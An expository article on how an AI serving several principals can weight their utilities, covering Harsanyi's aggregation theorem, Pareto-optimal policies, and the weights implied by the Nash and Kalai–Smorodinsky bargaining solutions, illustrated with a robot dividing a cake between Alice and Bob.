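# Weighted-sum objectives and shifting priority weights for an AI that serves several principals

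## Basic concepts for an AI with several principals

An AI system has several principals when it acts on behalf of two or more people, firms or states. A couple may share a household robot, or two governments may run one security system between them. Their wishes will sometimes conflict, so the machine needs a rule for how much each party's interests count. Under the usual proposal, the machine multiplies each party's utility (a number for how much that party values an outcome) by a priority weight and maximizes the sum. The economist John Harsanyi gave this weighted sum a formal basis in the 1950s.

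The parties have good reason to agree on the rule before they switch the machine on. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, starts from the case where they fail to agree and each party gets its own machine. A couple could end up with two household robots working against each other, and two states could end up in an arms race that leaves each side less time to check that its system is safe. Critch concludes that the question of whose values a shared system ought to serve is moot unless the parties find sharing attractive, because otherwise the system will never exist.

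Most current language models have no such rule. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training data that put every instruction under a single user role, and to training on human feedback, which usually reduces preferences to one score. They tested 26 models on tasks with several users, and nearly all followed instructions less accurately when the users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, Qwen3.5-397B from 92.4% to 82.0%, and GLM-5.3 only from 94.2% to 91.2%. The models were given a ranking of the users in these tests, so the errors indicate that they had trouble applying a known rule. Yang and colleagues leave the separate problem of choosing a rule to future work.

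### The cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot, owned by Alice and Bob, that will divide a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to either one or half to each. Alice and Bob each care only about their own share, and value no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30.

| What the robot does | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
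| Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 |

The first half of the cake is worth 20 to either of them and the second half only 10 more, and most of what follows depends on this drop in value.

### Principals, policies and beliefs

A **principal** is a person, firm or state on whose behalf the AI acts. Alice and Bob are principals. A neighbour who hopes for a slice is not a principal, but if Alice cares about him, her utility would reflect that. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes the same distinction. It defines principals as those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The model should also give weight to the interests of third parties, but not to their instructions.

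A **policy** is a rule for what the AI does after every possible history of observations and actions. "Halve every cake" and "halve a fresh cake, and give a stale one to Bob" are both policies. A policy may also use chance. For example, the robot could toss a coin and give the whole cake to the winner.

A principal's **utility** numbers summarize how they would choose among gambles. If Alice assigns 0 to no cake, 20 to half a cake and 30 to a whole cake, she is indifferent between getting half for certain and a two-in-three chance of getting the whole cake (otherwise nothing). The numbers don't measure how much she enjoys cake compared with Bob.

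The **expected utility** of a policy is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Under the coin toss, Alice's expected utility is $0.5 \times 30 + 0.5 \times 0 = 15$, and so is Bob's. Both would rather have a half, which gives each of them a utility of 20.

A principal's **prior** is the set of probabilities that the principal holds when the AI is set up. Principals often have different priors. If two firms share a security system, for example, one may think it 70% likely that the next attack will come by email, while the other thinks it 20% likely. Each will use its own figure to work out what a given policy is worth to it. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know one another's priors and have already revised them in light of the disagreement, so any remaining differences persist despite discussion. This is a strong assumption about a negotiation,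 because each side may gain by hiding what it thinks.

A judgment is **ex ante** if it is made before the AI observes anything, and **ex post** if it is made after the observations. Ex ante, the coin toss treats Alice and Bob equally, with an expected 15 each, but ex post, one has 30 and the other has nothing.

### Efficiency, disagreement and coalitions

A policy is **Pareto-optimal** if no change to it would benefit one principal without harming another. The coin toss fails this test because halving the cake gives both Alice and Bob a higher expected utility. Giving Alice the whole cake passes because Bob can gain only if she gives some up. The test therefore rules out wasteful policies, whether or not they are fair.

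Critch has used two versions of the definition. In the joint paper with Russell, a policy fails if some alternative is better for one principal and worse for nobody. "Pareto-optimal" on its own means this strict version. In Critch's own paper, a policy fails only if some alternative is better for every principal, and policies that pass this test are called **weakly** Pareto-optimal. Suppose half a cake fills Alice up, so she values the whole cake at 20, the same as half. Giving her all of it is then weakly optimal, because nothing could make her better off, but it is not strictly optimal, because Bob could have half without making her worse off.

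The **frontier** is the set of utility combinations that Pareto-optimal policies produce. In the cake example, it contains the three pairs in the table and every point on the line segments from (20, 20) to (30, 0) and to (0, 30), because the robot can randomize. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between halving the cake and giving Alice all of it, the expected utilities are 25 for Alice and 10 for Bob.

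Bargaining theory adds the **disagreement point**, which is the utilities that the principals get if they reach no agreement. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, describes John Nash's 1950 version of the problem, which has a set of utility pairs that some agreement could produce and a single pair for the status quo. If Alice and Bob cannot agree on a policy and the cake goes mouldy, the disagreement point is (0, 0). If Alice could bake a small cake of her own, worth 10 to her, it is (10, 0), and she has no reason to accept any policy that gives her less than 10. That rules out part of the frontier, including the policy that gives Bob everything.

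With three or more principals, groups as well as individuals can threaten to leave. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) defines a **coalition** as any non-empty group of players, and each coalition has a set of payoffs that it could secure for its members by itself. The **core** is the set of outcomes that no coalition could improve on for all its members by acting alone. With only Alice and Bob, an outcome is in the core if each gets at least their disagreement utility and no other feasible outcome would make both better off.

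For larger groups the core may be empty. In Serrano's example, any two of three players can claim one unit of a good by majority. Under any division, the shares of the three possible pairs add up to 2, because each player belongs to two pairs. At least one pair therefore holds two thirds or less and could take the whole unit by breaking away together, so no division is stable, even an equal one. An AI serving three principals with these powers could not find a policy that gave every pair a reason to stay. The inner core, a stricter version of the core, links coalitions to weights.

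### Why a weight means nothing without a scale

Give Alice the weight $w_A$ and Bob the weight $w_B$. The robot then picks the option for which

$$w_A U_A + w_B U_B$$

is largest. Only the ratio of the weights matters, because doubling both doubles every total and leaves the ranking as it was. It is therefore convenient to make them add up to 1.

With weights of one half each, the totals are 15 for giving Alice everything, 20 for halving the cake and 15 for giving Bob everything, so the robot halves it. It does the same for any $w_A$ between one third and two thirds. Above two thirds, $30w_A$ exceeds 20 and the robot gives Alice the whole cake; below one third, it gives Bob the whole cake. The division therefore stays the same over a fairly wide range of weights, but a small change past either threshold gives one person everything.

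We could also write Alice's utilities as 0, 200 and 300. She would still regard half a cake as equal to a two-in-three chance of the whole, and she would make the same choices as before. In expected utility theory, a person's preferences fix their utility function only up to multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant, as Karni and Weymark (2024) explain in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. But if the weights stay fixed, multiplying Alice's utilities by a positive number can change which option has the highest weighted sum.

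| What the robot does | Original scale, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Alice's scale × 10, weights 0.05 and 0.5 | Alice's scale × 10, weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 15 | 15 | 150 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 110 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Multiplying Alice's utility by 10 and dividing her weight by 10 leaves every total unchanged, so the policy is unchanged too. If her weight instead stays at one half, she gets the whole cake. The last two columns describe the same two people, but Bob gets no cake in the last one, which has "equal weights".

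The size of the unit used for Alice's utilities can affect the AI's decisions. Moving the zero point has no such effect, because adding 100 to all of her utilities would add $100w_A$ to every total. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) makes the same point about utilitarian sums in general, which require everyone's utility to be in the same units but not to have the same zero point. A ratio of weights works like an exchange rate between Alice's gains and Bob's, so nobody can judge whether a one-to-one ratio favors either of them without knowing the units of both utilities.

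"Equal weights" is therefore a substantive choice of scale, and it needs a defence. One defence is to compare directly how much people gain. Harsanyi thinks we make such comparisons all the time, for instance when we have a spare concert ticket and ask which friend would enjoy it most. He grants that we will often get them wrong, especially with people whose background is far from our own, but replies that a judgment can be mistaken without being meaningless. Other economists, most influentially Lionel Robbins, doubted that such comparisons mean anything. Harsanyi seems right about two friends and a ticket, but it is much harder to say what we would be comparing in the case of two governments.

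Karni and Weymark set each person's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1, so that half a cake counts as two thirds for both Alice and Bob. They add an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's axioms. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength on this scale, and nobody else minds either way, society should be indifferent. Together, these conditions imply equal weights on the rescaled utilities. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that choosing the 0–1 scale is a normative judgment, and that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being even if they do not. The scale does not reflect the difference between them if Bob is starving and Alice has just had lunch.

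The 0–1 scale also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the robot could wreck Alice's kitchen, which she puts at −270 on her original scale and Bob puts at 0. Her range grows from 30 to 300. After rescaling, getting no cake scores 0.9 for her, half the cake about 0.97 and the whole cake 1, while Bob's numbers stay at 0, 0.67 and 1. With equal weights, halving the cake scores about 1.63 and giving it all to Bob scores 1.9. Nobody wants the kitchen wrecked and the robot would never choose it, but adding it to the list makes the robot give Bob the whole cake instead of halving it. Principals who adopt this scale would have to bargain over the list of outcomes as hard as over the weights.

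### Who sets the weights, and do they stay fixed?

In much of the work on AI, the weights come from outside the system. Yang and colleagues write the problem of an assistant with several users as a weighted sum, subject to rules about rank and access to information. In their formulation, whoever specifies the task supplies each user's priority weight. Anthropic ranks the company first, then the operators who build products on its models, then the users, but gives no numerical weights. It adds that this is not a strict hierarchy, since users have some entitlements that operators cannot override.

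An outside authority of this kind exists inside a firm, or between a company and its customers. Two states have no authority above them to set the weights, and neither do Alice and Bob. They could bargain, look for weights that no coalition would reject, or copy what a market would have given them. They could also appeal to ethics, though that may not determine the weights. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, held that whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgments depends on how much factual information about the individuals is available.

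The other question is whether the weights should stay fixed once chosen. They can if the principals share the same beliefs, since every Pareto-optimal policy then maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights. But Alice and Bob may disagree about something the robot will observe, even something as trivial as the colour of the cake. Critch and Russell show that both can then do better, each judging by their own beliefs, if the weights shift towards whoever predicted correctly. Both would have to agree to this before seeing the cake, knowing that one of them will later regret it.

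## Why Pareto-optimal policies maximize weighted sums

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs. Each policy then corresponds to a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. If a policy is Pareto-optimal, then for some choice of weights, no other policy has a higher weighted sum of the two utilities.

### The supporting line

It begins with chance. Before observing anything, the robot can draw a random number, adopt policy $\pi$ with probability $p$ or policy $\pi'$ with probability $1-p$, and follow that policy from then on. Critch specifies that the machine makes this choice once and for all and does not flip between the two policies later. Alice's expected utility from the mixture is

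$$p\,E[U_A;\pi] + (1-p)\,E[U_A;\pi'],$$

and Bob's has the same form. The mixture's point therefore lies on the straight line between the points for $\pi$ and $\pi'$, and changing $p$ moves it along that line. A set that contains the whole segment between any two of its points is convex, so the set of achievable pairs is convex. If there are finitely many actions, observations and time steps, it is a polygon, and each corner is a policy that leaves nothing to chance. For the cake, the polygon is a triangle with corners (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30). The coin toss for the whole cake is at (15, 15), the midpoint of the lower edge.

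A Pareto-optimal policy achieves some point $(a, b)$. Both principals would be better off at any point above and to the right of it, so none of those points is achievable. They form a quadrant, which is convex like the achievable set, and a straight line can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap. The line must pass through $(a, b)$, because that point is both in the achievable set and at the corner of the quadrant. It is therefore a supporting line of the achievable set, meaning that it touches the set and leaves all of it on one side.

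The line has an equation of the form $w_A x + w_B y = c$, where $(w_A, w_B)$ is its normal, the direction perpendicular to it. We can choose the signs so that the sum is at most $c$ on the side containing the achievable set and at least $c$ on the side containing the quadrant. Then neither $w_A$ nor $w_B$ can be negative, because if $w_A$ were negative, for example, a point far enough to the right in the quadrant would have a sum below $c$. They cannot both be zero either, so we can rescale the equation to make them add up to 1 and use them as the weights. Every achievable pair has a weighted sum of at most $c$, and $(a, b)$ has exactly $c$, so $(a, b)$ maximizes the weighted sum. With three or more principals, the same argument works with a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent in place of the line.

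Nothing so far has used the assumption of common beliefs. Critch and Russell prove the same lemma with each principal's expected utility worked out from that principal's own prior. Common beliefs matter when the robot has to carry out the policy. If one set of probabilities serves for both principals, then

$$w_A E[U_A] + w_B E[U_B] = E[w_A U_A + w_B U_B],$$

and the robot can treat the weighted sum as a single utility function of its own. The value of a policy at the outset is then an average of its values after each possible observation, using probabilities that both principals accept. To maximize the average, the robot makes the best choice after each observation, with the same weights every time. If the principals' beliefs differ, there is no single set of probabilities to average with, and fixed weights can fail.

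### Reading the weights off the cake

The upper right edge of the triangle runs from (20, 20) to (30, 0). Along it, Alice gains 10 while Bob loses 20, so the changes cancel in the weighted sum when her weight is twice his, at $w_A = 2/3$. On the other upper edge, they cancel at $w_A = 1/3$. The slopes of the two edges therefore determine the weights at which the robot stops halving the cake.

| Alice's weight | Total, all to Alice | Total, half each | Total, all to Bob | The robot's choice |
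|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9 | 20 | 21 | All to Bob |
| 1/3 | 10 | 20 | 20 | Tie: half each or all to Bob |
| 0.50 | 15 | 20 | 15 | Half each |
| 2/3 | 20 | 20 | 10 | Tie: half each or all to Alice |
| 0.70 | 21 | 20 | 9 | All to Alice |

At the corner (20, 20), many lines touch the triangle without cutting into it, and each corresponds to different weights. The two principals would therefore get the same policy whether they set Alice's weight to 0.45 or 0.55.

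With a weight of exactly two thirds, by contrast, the supporting line lies along the whole upper right edge, so halving the cake, giving it all to Alice, and every lottery between those two have the same weighted total. If Alice and Bob had agreed on the lottery worth (25, 10), this weight would allow the robot to choose it but wouldn't require it to. They would also have to write the lottery into the agreement, because otherwise the robot could break the tie in any way.

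Ranges and ties come from the straight edges and sharp corners. Suppose instead that the robot can cut the cake anywhere, and that a share $x$ is worth $\sqrt{x}$ to whoever gets it. The frontier is then a quarter circle. Maximizing $w_A\sqrt{x} + w_B\sqrt{1-x}$ gives

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{w_A}{w_B}\right)^2,$$

so Alice gets half the cake at a weight of 0.5 and about 69% of it at 0.6. Each weight picks out a single division, and any change in the weights moves the knife.

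### Zero weights

If both weights are positive, a policy that maximizes the sum is Pareto-optimal in the strict sense, because any change that helped one principal without harming the other would raise the total. This argument fails if one weight is zero. In the earlier example, half a cake fills Alice up. With a weight of 1 on Alice and 0 on Bob, giving her the whole cake and splitting it equally both score 20, so the robot may give her all of it, which is only weakly Pareto-optimal.

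Three papers state the lemma in nearly the same words, with weights of zero or more, but they define Pareto optimality differently. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) formally adopts the weak definition from Critch's solo paper, and the lemma is correct in both. Critch and Russell use the strict definition, which makes one direction of the lemma false. Every strictly optimal policy maximizes some such weighted sum, but if a weight is zero, a policy can maximize the sum without being strictly optimal. The difference is easy to miss because Desai and colleagues also describe Pareto optimality informally in the strict sense.

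Requiring positive weights fixes this. For a polygon, the requirement rules out no strictly optimal points, because each one maximizes the weighted sum for some pair of positive weights. In the original example, giving Alice the whole cake needs only a weight above two thirds on her, not a weight of 1. On the quarter circle, the requirement does rule out a strictly optimal point. A first crumb is worth so much to Bob there that any positive weight on him gets him some cake. Giving Alice everything is still strictly optimal, since Bob can gain only at her expense, but it requires a weight of 1 on Alice and 0 on Bob. Principals who wanted that policy could use those weights and add an instruction to break any ties in Bob's favour.

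### Dents in the frontier

The proof relies on randomization to make the achievable set convex. Two governments might refuse to settle a dispute at random, and the set may then consist of a few separate points.

Suppose that the cake crumbles when cut, so that half of it is worth only 12. The robot has three options, (30, 0), (12, 12) and (0, 30), and cannot randomize. Halving the cake is Pareto-optimal, because each alternative leaves somebody with nothing. But its weighted sum is 12 for any weights, while the larger of $30w_A$ and $30w_B$ is always at least 15, so no weights make the robot halve the cake. At equal weights, the robot is indifferent between giving everything to Alice and giving everything to Bob, and ranks halving the cake last.

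More generally, if half a cake is worth $c$ to each of them, halving the cake maximizes the weighted sum when Alice's weight is between $1 - c/30$ and $c/30$. That range is one third to two thirds when $c = 20$, and about 0.47 to 0.53 when $c = 16$. When $c$ is below 15, no weight makes halving optimal.

Letting the robot toss a coin solves the problem, because the toss gives (15, 15) on average, which is better for both principals than (12, 12). Taking turns can also solve it. If the robot divides a cake every week and the principals care about their average share, it can give each of them the whole cake in alternate weeks. They can't take turns in a one-off decision, so principals who want a sure compromise there need a different objective, such as making the worse-off of the two as well off as possible. Developers who train a model on a weighted objective can also encounter dents in the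 Pareto frontier, though how much these matter in training is an empirical question.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Critch and Russell attach Harsanyi's name to the common-beliefs result, but what Harsanyi set out to prove in 1955 was different. He started from preferences, not from an efficient policy. Suppose that each individual ranks lotteries over outcomes, and that the group, or an observer judging on its behalf, ranks them as well. His conditions are:

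1. Each individual's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The group's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This condition is known as Pareto indifference.

The axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s, require a ranking of lotteries to be complete and consistent, to have no sudden jumps as probabilities change, and to satisfy independence. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportions preserves their order. A ranking that meets these conditions orders lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

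Under the theorem, the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. If two lotteries have the same expected utility for Alice and the same expected utility for Bob, then Alice and Bob are each indifferent between them, so the group must be as well. The group's expected utility can therefore depend only on Alice's and Bob's. Mixing two lotteries mixes all three expected utilities in the same proportions, and the only functions of two numbers that preserve this mixing are weighted sums plus a constant.

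According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake that later proofs, including those by Border, Selinger and Hammond, avoid. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves an approximate version of the theorem, in which a decision-maker whose choices nearly respect unanimous preferences follows a rule close to a weighted sum.

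Pareto indifference alone does not make the weights positive. A group that always wanted the opposite of what Alice wanted, and ignored Bob, would satisfy it. Positive weights require what Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, call Strong Pareto, which adds that if nobody prefers the second of two lotteries and somebody prefers the first, the group must prefer the first. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to AI agents, assumes only the weaker condition, Pareto indifference, so that the group can go against a sociopath when nobody else cares about the choice.

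The weights may also not be unique. Suppose a third principal, Carol, has a utility equal to Alice's plus Bob's. A group that adds up all three utilities has the same preferences as one that gives Alice and Bob a weight of 3 each and Carol a weight of −1, since both sums equal $2U_A + 2U_B$. Carol's negative weight therefore does not mean the group is working against her.

Harsanyi's conclusion is stronger than the supporting-line result in one respect, because the group uses the same weights for every set of options. The supporting line gives weights for one efficient policy in one set of options, and another set may need different weights. Suppose a robot always maximizes the smaller of the two expected utilities. Offered (10, 10), (40, 9) or a lottery between them, it picks (10, 10), which maximizes a weighted sum only if Alice's weight is at most 1/31. Offered (10, 10) or (9, 40) instead,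 it picks (10, 10) again, but now Alice's weight must be at least 30/31. Both choices are Pareto-optimal, but no fixed weights are consistent with both.

Such a robot violates the second condition. It ranks (30, 0) and (0, 30) equally, because somebody gets nothing in each, but it prefers a coin toss between them, which gives each principal 15 on average. Independence requires a mixture of two equally good lotteries to be exactly as good as either. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the condition in 1967 on similar grounds, arguing that a coin toss gives both people a fair chance, which a group might reasonably value. Anyone who agrees with him can reject Harsanyi's theorem and still accept the supporting-line proof, which assumes nothing about the group's preferences except that the chosen policy is efficient. That proof is enough for an AI that adopts one policy at the outset. Harsanyi's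 extra conditions matter for principals who want the same weights to govern every set of options the AI might face.

### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi believed that his theorem gave utilitarianism a new foundation. Amartya Sen replied in 1977 that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin). Utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go, and Sen saw no reason to assume that utilities based on choices among gambles measure that.

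In the cake example, Alice's indifference between half a cake and a two-in-three chance of a whole one has two possible explanations. The second half may do her less good than the first. Or perhaps it does her just as much good and she dislikes risk. Her welfare from no cake, half and a whole would then be 0, 15 and 30, while her utilities remain 0, 20 and 30. Suppose the same is true of Bob. With equal weights, the sum of utilities is 40 if the robot halves the cake and 30 if it gives one of them the whole. The sum of welfare is 30 however the robot divides it, so a utilitarian would have no reason to prefer an even split.

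John Weymark developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Expected utility theory starts from rankings alone, and economists represent those rankings with utilities that can be averaged over lotteries because this is convenient. Other numbers could represent the same rankings, with a more complicated formula for lotteries, but the group's utility would then no longer be a weighted sum. On this view, the weighted-sum form of Harsanyi's result comes from a choice of notation and has no moral significance.

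Sen was willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that society ought to maximize a weighted sum of these utilities. Harsanyi answered that, in that case, refusing to call them welfare only disguises the fact that society is acting on utilitarian principles. This misses Sen's point, because someone who adds up a quantity other than welfare is not a utilitarian, even if they call that quantity welfare.

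Later defenders did better. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that an argument by John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, though he did not think it settled the normative question. Fleurbaey and Mongin took up Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no independent concept of welfare to add up. They imagined an old-fashioned utilitarian observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and they assumed that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. The observer's ranking of riskless outcomes then follows both a sum of welfare and a weighted sum of utilities. If what people can get varies enough, the two formulas can agree only if each person's welfare is the same as their utility, apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

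In the risk-averse version of Alice and Bob, the utilitarian observer regards all three divisions of the cake as tied. By independence, a coin toss for the whole cake must tie with them too. But Alice and Bob both prefer a certain half, worth 20 to each, to the coin toss, worth 15 to each. The observer therefore has to give up either the expected-utility axioms or respect for a preference that everyone shares. Fleurbaey and Mongin think that no utilitarian theorist would claim the axioms are irrelevant to utilitarianism, though they grant that one could reject them as unappealing in themselves. The real disagreement seems to be over whether the axioms are appealing. Someone who thinks that people are often too timid about gambles with their own welfare might instead be willing to overrule Alice and Bob.

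Hilary Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi differently. She suggests that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to any one precise scale. People could say that a whole cake was better for Alice than half, but the meaning of the word did not settle whether the second half added exactly as much as the first. If so, Harsanyi proposed one way of making a vague idea precise, rather than confusing utility with some other well-defined quantity, and the dispute is largely about words. Greaves makes this claim about language tentatively, and it will not persuade anyone who, like Sen, thinks that introspection gives us a fair idea of how much better one outcome is than another.

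An AI's principals don't need to settle this argument if they only want an efficient policy, because efficiency depends on their own preferences among gambles, whether or not those preferences track their welfare. They do need to settle it if they want to defend a particular set of weights as morally right, but even if Harsanyi is completely correct, his argument does not supply the weights. Greaves accepts the separate criticism that Harsanyi's theorem supports only a weighted sum of welfare, and Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that their own weights may be unequal. Two governments could accept all of Harsanyi's axioms and still have to bargain over how much each of them counts.

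## Weights implied by the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions

Principals who cannot agree on weights may find it easier to agree on an outcome. A bargaining solution is a rule that takes the set of achievable utilities and the disagreement point and picks one achievable point. If that point is on the frontier, the supporting-line argument shows that some weights would make the AI choose it, and these weights are given by the normal to the frontier at that point. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which applies bargaining theory to agents who cannot interact, notes that the weights are unique if the frontier is smooth at the chosen point. If the point is at a corner, a range of weights would make the AI choose it.

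### Where the two solutions part

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two rational, equally skilled bargainers who know each other's preferences. His solution rests on four conditions:

1. No other achievable point is better for both.
2. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount.
3. Changing the unit or zero point of someone's utility makes no difference to the actual outcome.
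4. If the parties would choose a point from a large set of options, they still choose it when some of the other options disappear. This condition is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It maximizes the product of the two gains over the disagreement point,

$$(U_A - d_A)(U_B - d_B).$$

Economists call this product Nash welfare, and it also describes the outcome of some markets in which everyone starts with the same income.

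Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms. As Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets them out, they replace Nash's fourth condition with monotonicity. If the set of options grows and the most that Alice could hope for stays the same, Bob must not lose. The most that a principal could hope for, $a_A$ or $a_B$, is their highest utility among outcomes that leave the other no worse off than at the disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both principals the same fraction of their best attainable gain,

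$$\frac{U_A - d_A}{a_A - d_A} = \frac{U_B - d_B}{a_B - d_B},$$

and makes that fraction as large as possible.

In the original cake example, where half a cake is worth 20 and a whole one 30, both solutions halve the cake. Suppose the robot then learns to bake, and can give Alice the whole cake and Bob a bun worth 18 to him. Nash's rule picks this option, because $30 \times 18 = 540$ is greater than $20 \times 20 = 400$. Bob drops from 20 to 18 although the robot's options have only improved. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule chooses a lottery that gives each of them about 21.4 on average.

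The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also has an odd property, which is that removing an option nobody was going to use can change the outcome. If the robot can no longer give Alice all of the original cake, Nash's rule still halves it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves to 15 for Alice and 22.5 for Bob, because the most Alice could get has fallen to 20. The change reduces her utility by a quarter.

Both faults would matter for an AI whose abilities change. Under Nash's rule, Bob has a reason to stop the robot from learning to bake. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each principal has a reason to add extravagant options for themselves to the list. This second incentive seems worse because it arises even when nothing useful has changed.

 

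Adding a wrecked kitchen to the list of outcomes changed the 0–1 scale, but it does not affect the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because both measure gains from the disagreement point rather than from the worst outcome.

### Nash weights are one over the gain

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gains at the Nash solution. Nash's proof rescales the utilities so that both gains equal 1, which puts the solution at (1, 1). No achievable point then has rescaled gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a short step from (1, 1) towards it would raise the product above 1, and the robot could take that step by randomizing. In these units, therefore, the Nash solution maximizes the sum with equal weights. Back in the original units, every achievable point satisfies

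$$\frac{U_A - d_A}{g_A} + \frac{U_B - d_B}{g_B} \le 2.$$

The weights are therefore proportional to $1/g_A$ and $1/g_B$, and the weighted gains are equal: $w_A g_A = w_B g_B$.

If we multiply Alice's utilities by 10, her gain is ten times as large, her weight relative to Bob's is a tenth of what it was, and the robot does the same thing as before. The choice of units, which made "equal weights" arbitrary, therefore no longer matters. But this is because the rule doesn't compare how much each person benefits, so it can't take into account that Bob is starving and Alice has just eaten.

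A large weight does not indicate that a principal has done well in the bargain, either. When the robot learns to bake, the formula raises Bob's weight from 0.5 to 0.625, but his utility falls.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine items. Before trading, Bill values his goods at 12 and Jack values his at 6. The Nash solution raises these totals to 24 and 11, for gains of 12 and 5. The weights are inversely proportional to the gains, so Bill's and Jack's are in the ratio 5 to 12. An AI with those weights could decide the trade one item at a time, giving each item to the person whose weighted value for it is higher.

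| Item | Owner | Bill's utility × 5 | Jack's utility × 12 | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 10 | 48 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 10 | 24 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 10 | 12 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 10 | 24 | Jack |
| Box | Bill | 20 | 12 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 50 | 12 | Bill |
| Toy | Jack | 20 | 12 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 30 | 24 | Bill |
| Hat | Jack | 10 | 24 | Jack |

With equal weights on Nash's arbitrary units, Jack would be sure of getting only the book, worth 4 to him. The whip, bat and hat are worth the same to both, so either could get them. If Bill got all three, Jack would be worse off than if they had not traded.

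### One frontier, three sets of weights

Now let the robot cut a cake anywhere. Alice values a share $x$ at $\sqrt{x}$, while Bob values every crumb equally, so the rest is worth $1-x$ to him. The frontier is

$$U_B = 1 - U_A^2,$$

and the disagreement point is (0, 0). A small gain for Alice costs Bob $2U_A$ times as much, so the weights at any point satisfy $w_A/w_B = 2U_A$.

Nash's rule maximizes $U_A(1-U_A^2)$, which requires $3U_A^2 = 1$. Each principal's highest attainable utility is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects the point where $U_A = U_B$. Bob has a fallback of 0.3 in the last two rows of the table.

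| Rule | Alice's share of the cake | Utilities (Alice, Bob) | Weights (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 0.500, 0.750 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Nash | 33% | 0.577, 0.667 | 0.54, 0.46 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38% | 0.618, 0.618 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Nash, Bob's fallback 0.3 | 23% | 0.483, 0.767 | 0.49, 0.51 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, Bob's fallback 0.3 | 27% | 0.517, 0.733 | 0.51, 0.49 |

Unlike the Nash weights, which are proportional to one over each side's gain, the Kalai–Smorodinsky weights can't be calculated from the gains alone. Suppose Alice and Bob swap tastes, so that the frontier becomes $U_A = 1 - U_B^2$. The best attainable utilities remain 1 and 1 and the solution remains (0.618, 0.618), but the weights switch to 0.45 for Alice and 0.55 for Bob. The rule uses each side's best attainable gain to fix the ratio of the gains, and the weights depend on the slope of the frontier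 at the point with that ratio.

The principals should also bargain once, over everything the AI will do. Suppose Alice and Bob divide one cake on Monday with their original tastes and another on Tuesday with their tastes swapped, and each cares about their total utility over both days. If they apply Nash's rule to each day separately, the weights differ between the days and each gets 1.244. If the AI uses equal weights on both days, each gets 1.25. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* proves that if the frontiers are smooth and different parts of a joint plan maximize different weighted sums, another plan would be better for everyone.

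On a flatter frontier, tiny differences in the weights can greatly change the outcome. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) considers a frontier that runs in a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, ε), for small ε. With ε = 0.01, the Nash solution gives each side about 0.5, with weights of 0.497 and 0.503. Rounding both weights to 0.5 gives one side 1 and the other 0.01. Principals with a frontier like this would be safer writing the chosen policy into the agreement along with the weights.

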